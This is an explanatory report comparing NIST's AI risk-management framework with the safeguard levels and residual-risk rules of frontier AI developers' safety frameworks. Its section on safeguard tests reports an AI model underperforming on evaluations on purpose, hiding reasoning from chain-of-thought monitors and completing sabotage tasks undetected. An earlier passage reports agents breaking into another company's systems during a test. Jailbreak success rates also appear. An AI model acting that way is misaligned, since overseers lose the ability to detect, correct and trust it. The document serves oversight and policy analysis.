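# Safeguard levels and residual risk in frontier AI safety frameworks, compared with NIST risk treatment

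## What does NIST ask an organisation to do with a risk it has found?

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out in advance which dangerous abilities it will look for in its models, and what protections it will add once a model has them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish one. "Frontier" refers to the developer's most capable models, and the dangers are large, such as help with making a biological weapon or breaking into critical computer networks. Some protections are deployment safeguards, which guard against harmful use or harmful behaviour of a model in service. The model refuses certain requests, separate programs called classifiers screen inputs and outputs, staff monitor accounts, and the developer limits who gets access. Other protections are security safeguards, which guard against theft, leakage or tampering, above all of the model's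 weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy.

A frontier AI safety framework sets capability thresholds, which are written descriptions of the level of ability at which a developer must apply stronger safeguards. For example, a threshold might describe a model that gives someone with basic scientific training substantial help towards a known biological weapon. The developer tests the model and, if it judges that the model fits the description, applies the safeguard level attached to that threshold. Even good safeguards leave some chance of harm, which risk managers call residual risk, and somebody has to decide whether to go ahead despite it. Banks, engineering firms and IT departments have long had routines for making that decision, and the US government has written one for AI.

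The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations of any size or sector that design, deploy or use AI systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, wrote it on instructions from Congress. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of the guide that sets out what to do, has four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and culture, and runs through the other three. Map covers working out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Measure covers testing the system and tracking the risks, and Manage covers deciding what to do about them. Each function is divided into numbered outcomes, such as MANAGE 1.3, but NIST does not intend these outcomes as a checklist or a fixed sequence. A companion Playbook suggests ways to reach each outcome, and organisations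 can use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

### Which text is current

Version 1.0 of the AI RMF, from January 2023, is still the text to use, although NIST's main *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes it as "being revised". According to a note on the web version of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), this is partly because the White House, in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST will update the Playbook only after the AI RMF, and neither revision had appeared by early December 2026.

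It is hard to say how much will change. The edits listed in the Action Plan do not concern risk responses or residual risk, so the outcomes discussed below may well stay unchanged, but an outcome such as GOVERN 3, on workforce diversity, is an obvious candidate for editing or removal. NIST changes the first digit of the version number only for major revisions, so version 1.1 would indicate light editing and version 2.0 a rewrite.

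Two other documents supplement the AI Risk Management Framework, though they can look like revisions. NIST published a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for a further profile, on critical infrastructure, in April 2026. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but left legal definitions alone for now. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last modified the day after the order, still lists the framework under its old name.

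### Deciding whether to proceed, and what comes first

Under the outcome MANAGE 1.1, the organisation determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should go ahead. It will normally have considered this before, because NIST expects it to know enough for an initial "go/no-go" decision once it has finished mapping. By MANAGE 1.1 it should also have test results. NIST's *Manage*, the Playbook chapter on this function, describes the decision as a formal weighing of the system's risks against its benefits, and adds that an AI system may be the wrong tool for the task.

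NIST's *Map*, the Playbook chapter on mapping, gives two further pieces of advice on go/no-go decisions. First, an organisation that finds the risk prohibitively difficult to map may consider a "no-go". A poorly understood risk can therefore count against a system, though NIST says only that it "may". Second, the decision can take account of stakeholders' views but should stay independent of their financial or reputational interests. This is a demanding standard for a company deciding on its own product, because the company is the stakeholder with the most to gain and NIST makes the company's own executives responsible for such decisions.

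NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the first chapter of the AI RMF, defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. Under MANAGE 1.2, an organisation ranks its documented risks for treatment by impact, likelihood, and the resources or methods available. The last criterion is realistic because budgets are finite, but alone it would let an organisation treat a moderate risk with an easy fix before a grave one with no known fix. NIST partly limits this elsewhere by calling for the most urgent attention to the highest risks in a given context and to safety risks that could cause serious injury or death.

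Ranking risks by likelihood also requires someone to estimate that likelihood, and NIST acknowledges that often nobody can. The obstacles it lists include the lack of agreement on sound measurement methods and the gap between laboratory tests and real use. It warns that failure to measure a risk does not show that the risk is either high or low. Under MEASURE 1.1, NIST asks the organisation to document the risks that it will not or cannot measure, so that they stay on its list of risks.

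### Four responses to a risk

In MANAGE 1.3, the central provision, NIST asks an organisation to develop, plan and document a response to each risk it deems high priority. The organisation can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept the risk.

MANAGE 1.3 covers only "high priority" risks. An early draft covered all "enumerated" risks and included the phrase "transferring or sharing". A later draft narrowed the outcome to the most significant risks. UC Berkeley researchers who commented on that draft urged NIST to widen it again to all identified risks, but NIST kept the narrow version. An organisation can therefore satisfy MANAGE 1.3 without documenting any response to the risks it has ranked low, which is harmless if the ranking is right.

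NIST does not define the four responses in the Core, but their usual meanings in risk management are fairly well settled. Mitigating a risk means making the harm less likely or less severe. Transferring it means shifting the burden, usually the cost, to another party, and NIST mentions insurance policies, warranties and contracts in this context. Avoiding it means giving up the activity that creates it, and NIST speaks of risk avoidance when an organisation decides not to implement a system whose risks exceed its benefits. Accepting it means knowingly going ahead with the risk as it stands.

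In this invented example, a bank's chatbot answers customers' questions about loans. Each month it has 40,000 conversations about the fee for repaying a personal loan early. In testing, it quoted the wrong fee 0.5% of the time, and at that rate it would give 200 wrong answers a month. If one in ten of the customers who get a wrong answer acts on it and loses $150 on average, 20 customers lose a total of $3,000 a month.

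The bank first mitigates the risk by connecting the chatbot to the current table of fees and having it show customers the line it used. In new tests, the error rate falls to 0.05%, which means 20 wrong answers a month, two customers losing money, and a total loss of $300.

The bank could also avoid the risk by sending every question about fees to its staff. The chatbot would then make no mistakes about fees, but it also couldn't answer questions about them, and some risk would remain because staff make mistakes too. The bank decides to do this only for mortgages, where one wrong answer could cost a customer thousands of dollars.

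Next, the bank transfers some of the cost. Under a new contract, the chatbot's supplier reimburses any compensation the bank pays to misled customers. This reduces the bank's losses, but two customers a month are still misled, and any who don't notice the error get no compensation because they never claim it.

The bank accepts the remaining risk. This differs from doing nothing because someone with the authority to accept the risk has reviewed the remaining figure and agreed to it, and the decision is recorded. NIST suggests that organisations document both their decisions on risk tolerance and their procedures for accepting risk.

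A common place for such a record is a risk register, a running list of an organisation's risks with the treatment and status of each. NIST prescribes no format for one in the AI RMF outcomes. Registers are, however, the main subject of its guidance on cybersecurity, where Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, explain the value of combining risk measures from individual systems into a picture of the whole enterprise. The bank's entry might look like this:

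| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Chatbot quotes the wrong fee for early repayment of a personal loan |
| People affected | Customers who use the chatbot; co-borrowers who do not |
| Before treatment | 200 wrong answers a month; about 20 customers lose $3,000 in total |
| Priority | High |
| Mitigate | Chatbot reads from the current fee table and shows the line it used |
| Avoid | Staff answer all questions about mortgage fees |
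| Transfer | Supplier reimburses compensation that the bank pays |
| Residual risk | 20 wrong answers a month; about 2 customers lose $300 in total |
| Tolerance | At most 5 customers a month out of pocket |
| Decision | Accepted by the head of retail lending on 1 March; review after six months, or at once if the error rate passes 0.1% |
| Disclosure | Notice in the chat window: confirm the fee with staff before repaying |

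### Two wordings of residual risk

MANAGE 1.4 concerns the "Residual risk" row. NIST defines this term twice in the AI RMF, in different words. The opening chapter uses the definition from ISO Guide 73, an international vocabulary of risk management, which is "risk remaining after risk treatment". MANAGE 1.4 defines negative residual risks as "the sum of all unmitigated risks".

The ISO and NIST wordings agree about a risk that nobody has treated, but they differ about a risk that the organisation has reduced but not eliminated. Under the ISO wording, the bank's residual risk from wrong fees is the $300 a month that remains after the fix. Read literally, the wording in MANAGE 1.4 excludes that $300 because the bank has mitigated this risk. It includes only the problems that the bank left alone, such as a chatbot that sometimes gets a branch's opening hours wrong. NIST probably did not intend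 this. "Unmitigated" can also mean "the part that mitigation did not remove", and then the two wordings nearly agree.

The Playbook does not quite settle what counts as residual risk. In its explanation of MANAGE 1.4, NIST applies the term to risks that an organisation has chosen to accept or transfer, and in the suggested actions it adds risks "subject to minimal mitigation". A risk that remains after a great deal of mitigation fits neither description well. This gap matters little for the bank, but heavily mitigated risk is the main case for a frontier developer. The developer may have built elaborate safeguards to stop its model from helping with biological weapons, and the important question is how much danger remains despite them.

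By contrast, when a risk is transferred, MANAGE 1.4's unusual definition of residual risk is stricter than counting what remains after treatment. Once the supplier has agreed to reimburse the bank, a bank that looks only at its own books could report that almost nothing remains. But just as many customers still get the wrong fee. In that sense the contract has mitigated nothing, so under the wording of MANAGE 1.4 the risk still counts in full.

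NIST's definition also uses the word "sum", which requires a total, whereas the ISO definition works for one risk at a time. A total is useful because twenty small risks that look tolerable individually may not be tolerable together. But adding risks requires a common unit, and the bank can't easily add its dollar losses to the distress of a customer who missed a house purchase. The measurement problems that NIST itself describes make the addition harder. The ISO wording is probably better, provided that the organisation counts the harm to whoever suffers it and not only its own losses.

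### Who hears about it

In MANAGE 1.4, NIST asks an organisation to document the residual risks to end users and to "downstream acquirers" of AI systems, meaning organisations that buy or build on them. In the Playbook, NIST suggests that an organisation note in its risk response plans which risks it has accepted, transferred or barely mitigated, set up procedures for disclosing residual risks to "relevant downstream AI actors", and tell those actors about known limitations, requirements for safe operation and suitable warning labels. It also lists questions to answer in writing, including how accessible and current the information is for outsiders.

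This outcome does not mention people who neither buy nor use the system, such as a co-borrower in the bank's case who shares the loan but never opened the chat window. Other parts of the AI RMF include them. In the opening chapter, NIST says residual risk directly affects "end users or affected individuals and communities", although the next sentence, on the purpose of documentation, mentions only informing end users. In the Core, MAP 5 covers impacts on individuals, communities and society at large, MEASURE 3.3 calls for a way for affected communities to report problems, and under MANAGE 4.3 the organisation tells them about incidents and errors.

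NIST asks an organisation to consider bystanders when it assesses harm, to give them a channel for complaints, and to inform them after something has gone wrong. GOVERN 4.2 adds a general call to communicate about impacts "more broadly". None of NIST's outcomes specifically includes telling bystanders beforehand which risks the organisation has decided to leave in place. This omission matters little where the harm falls mostly on users, but it matters much more for the dangers that frontier safety frameworks address, because the victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic may never have used the model.

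### How much is too much

NIST deliberately does not set the level of residual risk an organisation may accept. It defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives, but "does not prescribe" it. Tolerances depend on context, may differ between organisations with different priorities and resources, and will probably change over time. Organisations should follow any limits that laws, regulations or professional guidelines already set. Where none exist, they "should define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves.

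An American bank can start from the framework that the OCC (2026), the federal office that supervises national banks, has given its examiners for evaluating banks' use of AI, including in customer service. An organisation in a field without such guidance has to choose its own number for risk tolerance, and NIST's only test is that the choice be "reasonable". NIST concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable in some contexts while the difficulties of specifying tolerance remain unresolved.

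In MAP 1.5, NIST asks the organisation to determine and document its risk tolerance, and suggests setting a maximum above which the organisation will not deploy the system, or will retire it early. In MEASURE 2.6, NIST asks the organisation to demonstrate before deployment that the system is safe and that its residual risk does not exceed the tolerance. In the bank's register, the fix reduced the risk to two customers, which is within the limit of five. Had the fix reduced the figure only to eight, the bank would have had to reduce the risk further, withdraw the feature, or raise its limit and explain why.

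That last option is the weak point of any limit an organisation sets for itself. When a system presents unacceptable levels of risk, NIST says, development and deployment should "cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". NIST's examples of unacceptable risk do not obviously depend on an organisation's own tolerance, although the words "unacceptable" and "sufficiently" seem to. The examples are cases where significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring, or "catastrophic risks are present". Even a firm with a very high tolerance would find it hard to argue that severe harm already occurring is acceptable.

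The example of catastrophic risk is the hardest to apply. If "present" means that a catastrophe is conceivable, developers following the advice would have to stop work on any model that crosses a threshold for catastrophic misuse, because they set such thresholds for harms they think are possible. If it means that a serious chance remains after treatment, they can continue with adequate safeguards. The phrase "until risks can be sufficiently managed" favours the second reading, but it sets no limit on how large the remaining chance can be. The AI RMF is voluntary, so NIST cannot make a developer stop under either reading.

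Like a risk tolerance, a capability threshold is a limit that an organisation sets in advance, but it marks how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards. This differs from a limit on risk because a very capable model with good safeguards may pose less risk than a weaker model with none. To do what NIST describes in MAP 1.5 and MEASURE 2.6, a frontier developer would also have to write down how much risk it will accept once the safeguards are working.

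## What safeguards do the frameworks require, and how much is enough?

Frontier safety frameworks deal mostly with mitigation, one of NIST's four responses to a risk. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a new model can stop work on it or restrict who gets it, but usually it adds safeguards so that it can release the model. Deployment safeguards such as refusals and classifiers work only while the developer runs the model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the classifiers and retrain it not to refuse, so the developer also needs security safeguards against theft. Security safeguards do not stop a customer from persuading the model to help with a weapon, so the developer needs both kinds.

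### Which abilities trigger stronger safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields. A High model makes an existing danger significantly worse, while a Critical model creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI counts only severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In the table below, a "misaligned" model is one that acts against its developer's intentions.

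| Field | High | Critical | Safeguards required at High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help to create a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without a human | Security controls; protection against misuse before external release |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a human, or carries out new kinds of attack from a broad instruction | The same, plus protection against a misaligned model before large-scale use inside OpenAI |
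| AI self-improvement | Helps OpenAI as much as giving every researcher a very able mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Security controls |

OpenAI compares the help its model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021, so the model can cross the threshold even if a rival's model already gives the same help.

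For Critical models, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as at release, but version 2 of its framework contains no Critical standard. OpenAI has committed to halting further development until it has written one. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it needed a broader approach than the current framework and would revise it. Version 2 was still the latest version in early December, three months after OpenAI released its first Critical model, GPT-6 Astra.

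Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since 8 July, has a threshold for known biological and chemical weapons that closely resembles OpenAI's High threshold. A model meets it if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. A higher threshold covers new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model meets this threshold if a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top programmes could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic assumes that only hundreds of such specialists exist.

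Anthropic's threshold for automated research currently covers only AI research. A model meets it if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. A model also meets it if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic's example of doubling starts from a year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the speed means making two such years of progress in one, for a gain of about 9 × 9 = 81 rather than 18.

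Anthropic added in July that this part of the test is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but only offset a slowdown from other causes, because overall progress has not doubled. Models could therefore do a large share of Anthropic's research without crossing the threshold, as long as they could not replace the whole research staff.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, has "critical capability levels" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, for harmful manipulation, and for machine-learning research. OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its framework in version 2. In April 2026, Google DeepMind also introduced "tracked capability levels" for significant but less severe risks that could appear in weaker models. It sets an alert threshold below each critical level to give itself time to prepare a response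 before a model reaches that level.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which the company announced in April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), begins with catastrophic outcomes in chemistry and biology, cybersecurity, and loss of control over AI. Meta then describes threat scenarios that could lead to each outcome and assesses whether a model would substantially contribute to one. It first rates the model's risk as critical, high, or "moderate or lower" without counting any safeguards.

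### Deployment safeguards

OpenAI chooses safeguards separately for each deployment, though it expects to reuse most of them. Its staff list the plausible ways the model could cause severe harm in that setting and find safeguards for each. They then decide how to measure whether a safeguard works and what result is good enough. For example, they might require a classifier that looks for requests about pathogens to catch 99% of harmful test requests. The 99% is hypothetical, because OpenAI gives no efficacy thresholds in the framework.

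OpenAI can use these measurements as evidence for claims about its safeguards against malicious users. It can claim robustness, meaning that these users cannot get the harmful help out of the model at all. The evidence might come from red-teaming, in which testers attack the model, or from counts of jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round refusals. OpenAI can instead claim that its monitoring will stop users before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. It might measure how many attacks the monitors detect, how fast human reviewers respond, and how long a newly found jailbreak takes to fix. It can also claim that the people with access are trustworthy, because it has checked their identities and widened access step by step.

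One such claim can be enough for each known route to harm, so not every layer has to work. This makes sense for a long hacking campaign, which a monitor can interrupt halfway. It is less reassuring in biology, where an attacker might need only a few complete answers, and closing the account afterwards does not take those answers back.

OpenAI can make a separate set of claims about misaligned models. It can claim that the model cannot carry out a harmful task on its own, that it has absorbed human values, or that it reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm. It can also claim that human or AI overseers will catch harmful actions, or that the model lacks the permissions and connections to carry them out. A "canary evaluation" can test the last claim by giving the model simpler, weaker versions of the real controls. If it cannot break out of those, the real ones will probably hold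 too. The claim that a model cannot act alone was much easier to make in April 2025 than it is now, when frontier models often work unattended on tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Before version 2, OpenAI judged its safeguards by repeating the capability tests on the safeguarded model, an approach it now calls flawed. It does not explain the flaw, but one problem is that a model that refuses every question gets a low score, which doesn't measure how long the refusals would last against a determined attacker.

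Anthropic's best-known safeguard level is ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. The company activated it in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold for biological and chemical weapons. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) describes the deployment safeguards as it planned them in October 2024, in four layers:

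- Access controls match the safeguards to the users. A vetted partner with a beneficial purpose may get looser ones.
- Real-time classifiers check prompts, and check the model's answer while it is still being written, so that they can cut it off.
- Slower monitoring examines conversations afterwards. A small, cheap model might scan everything and pass suspicious cases to a stronger one.
- A rapid-response team fixes jailbreaks that the monitoring or outside testers discover, and retrains the classifiers on them.

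In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on the ASL-3 protections. The one fairly concrete minimum is that the classifiers must be at least as robust as its initial Constitutional Classifiers. These are named after the written list of rules that Anthropic uses to generate their training examples. The protections also include red-teaming, bug bounties and intelligence about attackers' methods.

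Google DeepMind prescribes a process and leaves the choice of safeguards largely open until a model reaches a threshold. Staff apply measures such as safety training and monitoring, test them, and assess the residual risk. When a model reaches a critical capability level, they must also write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use. For misuse risks, Google DeepMind requires these deployment safeguards only when it releases the model externally. For risks from machine-learning research, it also requires them for high-risk internal use, because a model that helps build its successors can do damage even if it is never released.

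### Security safeguards

Appendix C of OpenAI's framework lists the security practices required for High models. OpenAI must map the ways an attacker could reach the model and build several layers of defence, with separated networks and encrypted data. Staff get only the access their jobs require, log in with multi-factor authentication, and need several people's approval to change critical infrastructure. A team watches for intrusions around the clock. Outside auditors validate the controls regularly, and OpenAI publishes a summary of the findings.

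Many of the security controls in the appendix to OpenAI's framework would also suit a bank, and OpenAI says its practices align with general standards such as ISO 27001 and NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. This helps auditors, who already know how to check such controls. But the appendix does not specify which attackers the controls must stop, and controls that stop a criminal gang may not stop a foreign intelligence service.

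RAND, an American research institute, published a scale in 2024 that is built around that question. Each of its security levels describes the strongest attacker that a developer should be able to keep away from its model weights:

| RAND level | Attacks that the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professional hackers |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
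| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers, chiefly states |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those powers |

RAND defines each level by the attacker, but also suggests measures that would roughly reach each level. Of the four companies, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have built the scale into their frameworks. Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that can help create new biological weapons or automate AI research. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a recommended security level, based on RAND's, for each of its critical capability levels. An analysis of the current version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes a heightened "Security Level 2+". RAND's scale has no such level, though the name suggests one between SL2 and SL3.

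A model can pass without meeting the recommended security level if Google DeepMind judges its security adequate for another reason, such as rivals protecting similar models no better.

The security half of ASL-3 also began as a list. The controls that Anthropic planned in 2024 included temporary access to the weights with a colleague's approval, computers that run only approved software, fake model weights as bait for intruders, and regular sweeps of the offices for listening devices. In May 2025 Anthropic added limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large files, these limits give the security team more time to notice a theft.

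A list like this leaves open which attackers the protections are meant to stop, and Anthropic narrowed that group shortly before the standard came into force. Version 2.2 of the policy, also from May 2025, removed sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders from the attackers that the ASL-3 security standard must protect against. Anthropic argued that a catastrophe with known biological weapons would require many people to obtain an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak (one method that works on nearly any forbidden question) was more likely than theft to give them one. The argument has some force, but it depends on thieves not sharing the weights, since anyone who posted them online would give everybody an unguarded model. The standard falls short of RAND's SL3, at least on insiders.

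Security measures now also have to contain the model itself. OpenAI began requiring stronger isolation and automatic monitoring for training runs after its agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. On-call staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Appendix C, written more than a year earlier, already requires workload isolation and gives sandboxes and AI monitors as examples of safeguards against a misaligned model, but it has no 30-minute rule or specific requirements for training runs.

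### When the safeguards are good enough

OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, decides whether they do by considering how capable the model is, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk other companies' models already pose. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or call for stronger safeguards or a more limited release. It must be "confident" to recommend release, but OpenAI does not define "confident" or "sufficiently" as a probability.

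OpenAI announced version 2 of its framework in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promising stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* credits OpenAI with clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together, but objects that the sections on safeguards mostly state no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The objection seems right about the public text. OpenAI requires an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, which disciplines its staff, but it can set that threshold at launch and need not disclose it.

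Google DeepMind uses the vocabulary of risk management more fully than OpenAI does. It assesses the "inherent" risk without safeguards, then the residual risk with them, and then decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. A model that has crossed a misuse threshold passes if the safeguards "have brought the residual risk of harm to an acceptable level", which largely restates the question of how much is enough. Google DeepMind lists considerations such as the effectiveness of the safeguards, the scale of the release and the record of past incidents, and it wants mitigation to be proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". It also admits that its assessments will often involve subjective analysis.

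Meta uses similar wording but defines residual risk more concretely. Its residual-risk analysis determines a model's risk level "after mitigations are applied", usually through a threat-modelling exercise. Staff assess how far the model would contribute to one of the threat scenarios, first without safeguards and then with them. A reader of Meta's reports can in principle compare the two answers to see what the safeguards achieved. Meta would release such a model once it has "defined, implemented, and validated" the safeguards. It commits to publishing enough evidence to justify its residual-risk rating and to explaining why it considers the mitigations adequate.

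Anthropic used to make the firmest promise of the four. Until February 2026 it committed itself to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. In version 3 it separated what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and said that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations alone. For the thresholds described above, the two sets of measures are:

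| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological and chemical weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the product or by stealing the weights |
| New biological and chemical weapons | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use; identify the most worrying pathways and advise policymakers on early detection | The same argument, extended to well-funded and well-staffed attackers; security probably around SL4 |
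| Automated AI research | Ambitious research on security; logs of all critical AI development, with AI searching them for problems; alignment assessments; internal testers who find jailbreaks better than the bug-bounty participants do; published reports with outside review | A strong argument that covers users backed by leading states, company insiders up to the chief executive, and the models themselves; security probably around SL4 |

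For known weapons, Anthropic's plan nearly matches the recommendation, and Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard continuously, though it gives no guarantee. It states no such expectation for new weapons. Its plan for those starts from ASL-3, a standard that does not cover an insider working for a state, while the recommendation calls for security against ordinary state operations. For automated research, the plan is to "explore" ways of reaching unprecedented security. Anthropic broadly expects to lead the industry in practices that reduce the risk, but a company can lead its industry and still have inadequate safeguards. As an exception, Anthropic promises to delay its models if necessary when it has a clear lead or its competitors have strong protections of their own.

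### What an outsider can check

The requirements described so far are of three types. Some list controls, as OpenAI's security appendix does. Others set an outcome, such as keeping certain kinds of attackers away from the weights or reducing residual risk to a given rating. The rest require an argument, as in Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations and Google DeepMind's safety cases. OpenAI's requirements for deployment safeguards combine an outcome ("sufficiently minimize") with claims that amount to an argument that it has been achieved.

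Anthropic has used all three approaches in turn. Early versions of its policy defined the safety levels by lists of specific controls. In October 2024, it rewrote the ASL-3 requirements to focus on outcomes, so that it could change the methods as it learned more. In version 3, it calls the lists "overly rigid" for future models and defines the standard by the argument a developer should be able to make.

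The threshold for novices and known biological weapons, which is essentially the same at OpenAI and Anthropic, shows what difference this makes to an outsider. The wordings below are simplified.

| Type of requirement | Example for this threshold | What an outsider can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of controls | A classifier screens every prompt and answer; two people must approve access to the weights | Whether each control exists and operates | Whether the controls are enough |
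| Outcome | No novice can get meaningful help with a weapon from the model or from stolen weights | Whether the testers' own attacks succeed | Whether a better attack would |
| Argument | The developer makes a strong argument that small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Whether the reasoning and the published evidence hold up | What counts as "strong", and what the developer left out |

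An auditor can check a list of required safeguards by answering yes or no for each item. This requires access to the company but no special knowledge of biology, and two auditors would probably agree. However, a developer could pass with a classifier that is easy to fool, unless the list also specifies how well the classifier must perform. The list can also become outdated, since a control that was adequate against the jailbreaks of 2025 may be useless a year later, even though a developer using it would still comply.

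An outcome is harder to fake than a list of controls. If a tester without a biology background gets a working recipe out of the model, the developer has failed, however many controls it has. Failure to find a recipe is weaker evidence of safety, because the testers may have been unlucky or had too little time. Few outsiders can test security at all, since no company will let strangers try to steal its most valuable asset without strict conditions.

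An argument can cover things that neither a list nor a test captures, such as why a novice with a recipe would still fail in the laboratory. The developer can also update it as new attacks appear. But under the current frameworks, the developer both writes the argument and decides whether it is strong enough. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and thinks the best solution would be for third parties to decide which developers need to make such arguments and which arguments are adequate. Until that happens, outsiders can publish a rebuttal but cannot overrule the developer's decision.

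The move from lists of required controls to arguments probably improves safeguards at companies that try hard, but gives weaker protection against companies that don't. Including a short list of minimum controls in each argument would restore some of that protection. Anthropic's promise to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first ones is a rare example so far.

Access is the other obstacle, and OpenAI has started to address it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced that staff from the research organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring in a secure environment on its premises. This arrangement could let them see efficacy thresholds and test results that the public cannot.

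### How the safeguards have done in tests

Some of the clearest results come from tests of classifiers. In January 2025 Anthropic reported testing an early version of its Constitutional Classifiers on 10,000 artificially generated jailbreak attempts. The success rate was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. But in a public contest the following month, four participants got past all eight levels of questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

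The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reached a similar conclusion. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 says the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, though they were becoming harder to find in some cases. For biological misuse, its experts needed about ten minutes to find one in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later. Seven hours of expert work would deter many novices but not a determined group, and once someone has published a jailbreak, the next user needs only minutes.

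For cyberattacks, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra on a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. This is not an estimate of the actual risk, because real attempts are not independent and classifiers and account monitoring back up the refusals. But the possibility of repeated attempts explains why OpenAI doesn't rely on refusals alone.

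The evidence on monitoring for misaligned behaviour is less encouraging. Such monitors depend partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it deliberately did badly on evaluations without being caught and sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. The same release reports that Astra was better aligned than Sol in OpenAI's tests and more likely to respect security restrictions. Under OpenAI's rule that one sound claim can cover a route to harm, good alignment results could make up for weaker oversight. That is risky because oversight would be needed to prevent harm if the alignment tests were wrong.

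## When do developers avoid or transfer a risk instead of reducing it?

A developer that doubts its safeguards can avoid the risk by giving up the activity that creates it, or transfer the cost to someone else. To avoid a risk, frontier developers can stop developing a model, keep a finished one from the public, limit who may use it, remove a dangerous ability, or withdraw a model after release. Most of these steps avoid only part of the risk, and developers rely on safeguards to reduce the rest.

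Some measures can be classed as either avoiding or mitigating a risk. OpenAI lists filtered training data and restricted access among its safeguards, so it treats both as mitigation. A risk manager could equally classify restricted access as avoidance, at least for the people who are denied access.

### Halting development

In all three of its fields, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has written the missing Critical standard. To continue, it must also have safeguards that work well enough during development. OpenAI writes the standard and judges the safeguards itself, so it decides when both conditions are met.

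OpenAI does not define "further development". The phrase must cover training a stronger version of the model, but it may or may not cover testing the model, using it inside the company or training it to behave better. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, so it probably saw the halt as a fallback it would not need. It was wrong about which would come first. Its pauses over GPT-6 Astra are the closest the rule has come to a real test.

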